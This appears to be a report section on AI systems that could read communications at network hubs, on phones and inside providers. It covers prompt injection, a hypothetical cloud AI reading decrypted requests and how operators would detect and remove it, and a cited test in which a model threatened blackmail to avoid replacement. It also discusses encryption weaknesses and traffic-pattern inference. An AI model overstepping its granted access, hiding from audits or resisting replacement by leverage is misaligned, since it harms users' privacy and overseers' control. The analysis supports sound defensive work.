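An assistant can also be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message or web page and the model follows them. An assistant with access to both Signal and e-mail might then send private messages to a stranger. Meta says features built on Private Processing don't share data with anyone else, so hidden instructions can't make them send it to an attacker. Web search is a partial exception, and Meta cites prompt injection as a reason for limiting the number of queries.

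Apple and Meta answer the wider concern by pointing to their secure servers, which address what happens after text leaves the phone. The servers don't give Signal a say in whether an assistant reads its window, or Ben a say in whether Ana shares his messages.

### Use of private AI services

Private AI is also available outside the large companies' products. Moxie Marlinspike, who co-developed the Signal protocol, runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. Constantin (2026), in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*, reports that he objects to AI companies' surveillance of their users. The companies have a reason to read some prompts, since a user may be asking for help with a cyberattack or a weapon. A provider that can't read prompts has to build its checks into the model or the protected server, and is less likely to notice when someone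 spreads a dangerous project over many innocent-looking requests.

Neither Apple nor Meta publishes how many people use its private AI service or how many requests it handles. In the program for a June 2026 conference talk, WhatsApp engineers described Private Processing as "one of the first large-scale applications" of confidential computing, the industry's name for this use of secure hardware (Hui (2026)). WhatsApp has billions of users, but the number who have asked it for a summary isn't public. There is also no published figure for the share of all AI prompts that providers cannot read.

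## Would exposure neutralize an AI watching a hub?

The operators of a hub might discover that an AI system working there has been reading traffic for purposes they did not give it, such as collecting trade secrets or learning which employees want to replace it. After the NSA's taps were exposed in 2013, companies encrypted the lines. Encryption works against a machine that lacks the key, but a company may have given its AI the key, or the plaintext itself, as part of the job.

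The case is hypothetical, though researchers have tested a small version of it. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 leading models of the time control of a fictional company's e-mail. In one test, the messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 percent of runs. The researchers had designed the test to leave the model few other options, and they had seen no such behavior in real use. The result is therefore weak evidence about how often this would happen, but it shows that a model can use mail it was allowed to read for its own purposes.

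### On the line, inside the provider and on the phone

An AI on the line runs on equipment that only carries traffic, such as an internet provider's routers. It can read what a cable tap can read, so transport encryption hides the content from it. The companies that control both ends of a connection can apply that encryption without the carrier's help, and they already do so for most web pages.

An AI inside the provider works on machines that decrypt Ana's messages, so HTTPS doesn't hide them from it. The provider can remove the AI or cut off its access to plaintext. It can also give up its own access by adopting end-to-end encryption, which would keep every AI on its servers, including any installed later, from reading the messages. Ana can't do any of this herself, but she can move to another service.

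An AI on Ana's phone can read a message before the phone encrypts it. If the assistant sends text from millions of phones to the same servers, those servers become a hub. The maker of the assistant or the operating system has to fix this. Apps such as Signal can hide their windows from the assistant where the operating system allows it, and Ana can turn the assistant off, but only on her own phone. If one phone in five runs the assistant, a group of ten phones has about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of including at least one that does.

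| Where the AI is | What it can read | What would blind it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the line | Metadata, and any unencrypted content | Transport encryption, for content only | The companies at both ends |
| Inside the provider | Whatever the provider decrypts | Removal, narrower access or end-to-end encryption | The provider |
| On the user's phone | Whatever the phone displays to it | Removal, or blocking it from the app | The maker of the assistant or operating system, the app maker, or each user |

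### An AI that manages a cloud provider's network

A cloud provider rents out computers over the internet, and its machines may run thousands of other companies' websites. Suppose a provider uses an AI system to choose routes, find faults and change the settings of its network equipment.

The provider handles 100 million requests a day. Customers' own software decrypts 30 million of them, and the AI sees only the addresses, times and sizes of those requests. The provider's front-end servers decrypt the other 70 million to block attacks and spread the load, and the AI can open copies of those when it investigates a fault. Its position is therefore 30 percent neutralized before anyone suspects it, by the measure used for the 2013 taps (1 − R/T).

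An engineer then discovers that the AI has been opening copies that have nothing to do with faults. The provider cancels the credentials the AI uses to log in to other machines. If the staff can run the network by hand, the AI loses access to all 100 million daily requests within hours. If they can run only half of it and leave the rest to the AI, it can still read 35 million requests a day, so its position is 65 percent neutralized until they find a substitute.

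The provider may have a better choice than removing the AI entirely. Routing depends mainly on how much data is going where, and hardly ever on the content of a web page. The provider could therefore let the AI keep changing routes but stop it from opening decrypted requests. This would completely end its access to content while keeping the network running. However, the AI would still have the metadata and the power to redirect or block traffic, and trusting it with that power seems unwise after such a discovery.

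Next, the provider has to replace any encryption keys the AI could have copied. Automated certificates make this much easier than it was in 2013. Forward secrecy helps protect traffic recorded earlier.

None of this recovers what the AI has already read. If it saved 1 percent of the readable requests over 90 days, it has 63 million. The provider can delete copies on its own machines but has no control over copies that have been moved elsewhere.

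### Why the response could be faster than in 2013

Google and Yahoo could not remove the MUSCULAR tap because it was on fiber that other companies ran. They had to encrypt the traffic instead, which took Yahoo months. But the owner of an AI system can switch it off, much as T-Mobile's staff cut off the machine that Salt Typhoon had compromised.

The AI would probably also have less protection than an intelligence agency. The NSA had court-approved powers and a government that wanted the collection to continue. An AI pursuing its own ends has no legal right to stay, and its operator would usually have good commercial reasons to remove it. This is an inference, and it could be wrong. European governments tolerated the SWIFT program after its exposure because they valued the results, and an operator that profits from its AI might likewise accept a promise of better behavior.

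Companies would also start with far more encryption on websites and in messaging apps than they had in 2013. Even before anyone discovered it, an AI monitoring a carrier's line could read little of the traffic, because much of the remedy adopted after the Snowden disclosures would already be working.

A few companies can also change the software on billions of devices. On 2 December 2026, the NSA warned of new weaknesses in encryption, and Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed a faster move to post-quantum methods the same day, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. They include the makers of the main phone operating systems and the most popular browser, and the largest cloud companies. By contrast, Yahoo and Microsoft took weeks to announce their plans after MUSCULAR. But a joint statement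 doesn't protect any traffic by itself, and most of the deadlines set in 2026 fall in 2027.

### Why it could be slower

An AI inside a service may need plaintext to do its work, as a chatbot does. Such a service couldn't function if encryption kept the model from reading the text. Secure hardware doesn't solve the problem, because the model still reads the text there. The only complete remedy is to stop using the model.

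Replacing an exposed AI may not help much. Many companies rent their models from the same few developers, so the replacement may be another copy of the same model, or a related one with the same fault. If the fault came from training, every operator using that model would have reason to act at once. The developer could fix every copy with one update, but only after understanding what went wrong. Until then, each operator would have to choose between using a suspect system and using none.

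Some writers think this kind of dependence could make AI systems very hard to remove. Paul Christiano, in *What failure looks like* (2019), imagined influence-seeking systems that gain power by being useful, until society could not recover from many automated systems failing together. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control without any AI seeking power. Companies that replace employees with AI outcompete those that don't, and they lose some of the ability to correct mistakes when those employees leave. At the cloud provider, nobody would remember how to run the network by hand.

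Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this account in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect organizations to adopt AI slowly where errors could do serious harm, and to keep control of it through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what each system can reach. The cloud example partly supports them, since an AI that never had access to decrypted requests could not have read them. But companies don't always take such precautions. Salt Typhoon got into telephone carriers through publicly known flaws they had not fixed. I would expect a response to take hours or months depending mostly on whether the operator had kept a working fallback.

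### How anyone would find out

The MUSCULAR tap ran for more than four years before the Washington Post reported it, and exposing it required an insider with documents. Those documents also established the tap's purpose, because the NSA had described it in its own slides.

An AI on its operator's own machines should be easier to catch than a tap on someone else's fiber. The operator can record every file the AI opens and keep the records where the AI can't change them. Suppose the cloud provider's AI opens 10,000 decrypted requests a day, 50 of them improperly, and a reviewer checks 100 at random. The reviewer has about a 39 percent chance of finding an improper one in a day's sample and about a 97 percent chance over a week.

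The reviewer still has to recognize misuse. A record may show that the AI opened a customer's request at 3:14, but the AI may open hundreds of similar requests for good reasons. Evidence of what it did with the information would be more convincing but might take much longer to find. People also have to believe the evidence. The early warning about Dual EC had little effect until the Snowden documents supported it.

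The operator may also keep the discovery quiet. VandeHei reports that in 2026 the AI companies' discussions with the US government about weaknesses in encryption stayed secret for months. The security expert Christopher Soghoian complains that the public still does not know which algorithms are affected. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) he writes that, as he understands it, the people who know have had to promise secrecy. The standards agency NIST has said very little, so the most useful source of technical information is the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

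Secrecy can give engineers time to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. An operator could likewise remove a watching AI, and so end the surveillance, before telling anyone. But while it kept quiet, Ana would not know that someone might hold copies of her messages, and other companies using the same model would not know to check their own systems.

### Whether the encryption would hold

So far, the AI watching the hub has been no better than an ordinary tap at reading encrypted traffic. A very capable system might do better in several ways, and these would need different fixes.

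| Method | What the watcher gets | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the mathematics | The key, and with it the content | New algorithms on both ends of the connection |
| Exploiting faulty software | Keys or plaintext from the flawed machine | An update to that software |
| Studying traffic patterns | A guess about the content | Disguising the size and timing of the data |

Heartbleed was a software fault, and owners repaired most vulnerable servers within a month. Exploiting such a bug requires sending data to the server, so an AI doing so would no longer be only watching the line. A mathematical weakness in an encryption method takes longer to fix, because both ends of a connection need to support the new method. A watcher can exploit that weakness using only recorded traffic.

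In September 2026, Pimpale's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* warned that public-key encryption rests on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might overturn. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December confirmed part of that warning. The companies' researchers had found the weaknesses, which have always existed, while testing unreleased models. The companies have restricted access to the findings and now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had planned.

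US agencies had announced the discoveries three days earlier. In a statement quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), they said that the findings "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that many websites use.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a quantum attack would be a serious threat only if someone had made great progress in building a quantum computer. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed and advised people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Both remarks appear in Tsai (2026), *NSA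 Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. Prince knows more than Valsorda, but he may have named a broad category to avoid revealing the specific one affected.

If Valsorda is right, the weak curves include Curve25519, which became popular after 2013 partly because people considered it free of NSA influence. That independence made a deliberate back door unlikely, but it did not protect against an undiscovered flaw. Post-quantum key agreement already gave most human web traffic to Cloudflare added protection, but much of the rest would depend on the weak curves.

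Even then, an AI watching the hub might not be able to read all of that traffic. The labs think they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power, which suggests that an attack would be expensive. Forward secrecy gives each connection its own secret, so if breaking one cost $1,000, breaking a million would cost $1 billion, unless the attacker could reuse much of the work. Nobody has published the real cost, and it would probably fall as methods improved.

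### The request to pause research

The Trump administration asked the labs to pause their work on breaking encryption, but VandeHei could not establish whether they all did. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story of 7 December in the Jerusalem Post, cites unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The companies do not mention a pause in their joint statement.

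According to the same sources, the NSA is considering further restrictions. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might get the first look at important findings. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when.

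The request has an obvious defense. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the labs' results, and nobody can steal an attack that the labs have not developed. A few months' delay would also let more websites and apps move to safer methods.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, objects to slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser, 2026). She accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and allow time for repairs. But she argues that nobody can keep mathematical discoveries inside one country or a few labs, so a pause would not stop adversaries from making them. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in wider use of cryptography.

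Her argument about containment is persuasive, since two companies had already found weaknesses separately. A pause could still help, because an adversary with weaker models might need another year. The value of further research also depends on its target. Engineers already plan to retire RSA and elliptic curves, so defenders would learn fairly little from a better attack on them and much more from attacks on their replacements. On 30 November Anthropic published AI-assisted findings on lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum methods, including ML-KEM. According to Goldwasser, the new quantum attack would need astronomical resources to threaten systems in use, and the work did not improve attacks by ordinary computers on the mainstream methods. It is better to learn this before the whole internet depends on post-quantum methods.

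The NSA's history is another reason for caution about giving it the first look. The agency breaks codes and also advises people on how to protect themselves, and it appears to have planted the back door in Dual EC. It could keep a useful weakness to itself, though in December 2026 it instead urged people to replace the weak methods, sooner than even the companies had expected.

### What an AI could infer from traffic patterns

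An AI monitoring encrypted traffic can learn something about a conversation without breaking the encryption. Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft demonstrated this with chatbot conversations in *Whisper Leak* (2025).

Most chatbots send their answers a few letters at a time, as the model produces them. TLS encrypts the letters but barely changes their number. If each packet of data carries one word and 100 bytes of overhead, "money laundering" produces packets of 105 and 110 bytes. Many other pairs of words would produce the same sizes, but a long answer produces hundreds of packets, and their sizes and timing form a pattern. McDonald and Bar Or trained programs to recognize the patterns typical of a chosen topic.

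The method worked on most of the 28 models the researchers tested. They estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, the program could find 5 to 20 percent of those conversations for many models without a false alarm. Among a million conversations, 100 of them about money laundering, it would correctly flag 5 to 20 and no others. Real traffic is messier than a test, so some false alarms would be likely. The watcher also has to choose the topic in advance and collect examples from the same chatbot.

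The service can make this harder by adding random padding, sending several words together or inserting dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that each helped but none gave complete protection. Several companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, added defenses after the researchers warned them. One change on a company's servers protects all its users, as turning on STARTTLS did for e-mail. But padding uses more data, and grouping words makes the answer appear less smoothly. To hide the patterns completely, a company would have to send the same amount of data at the same pace whatever the user asked.
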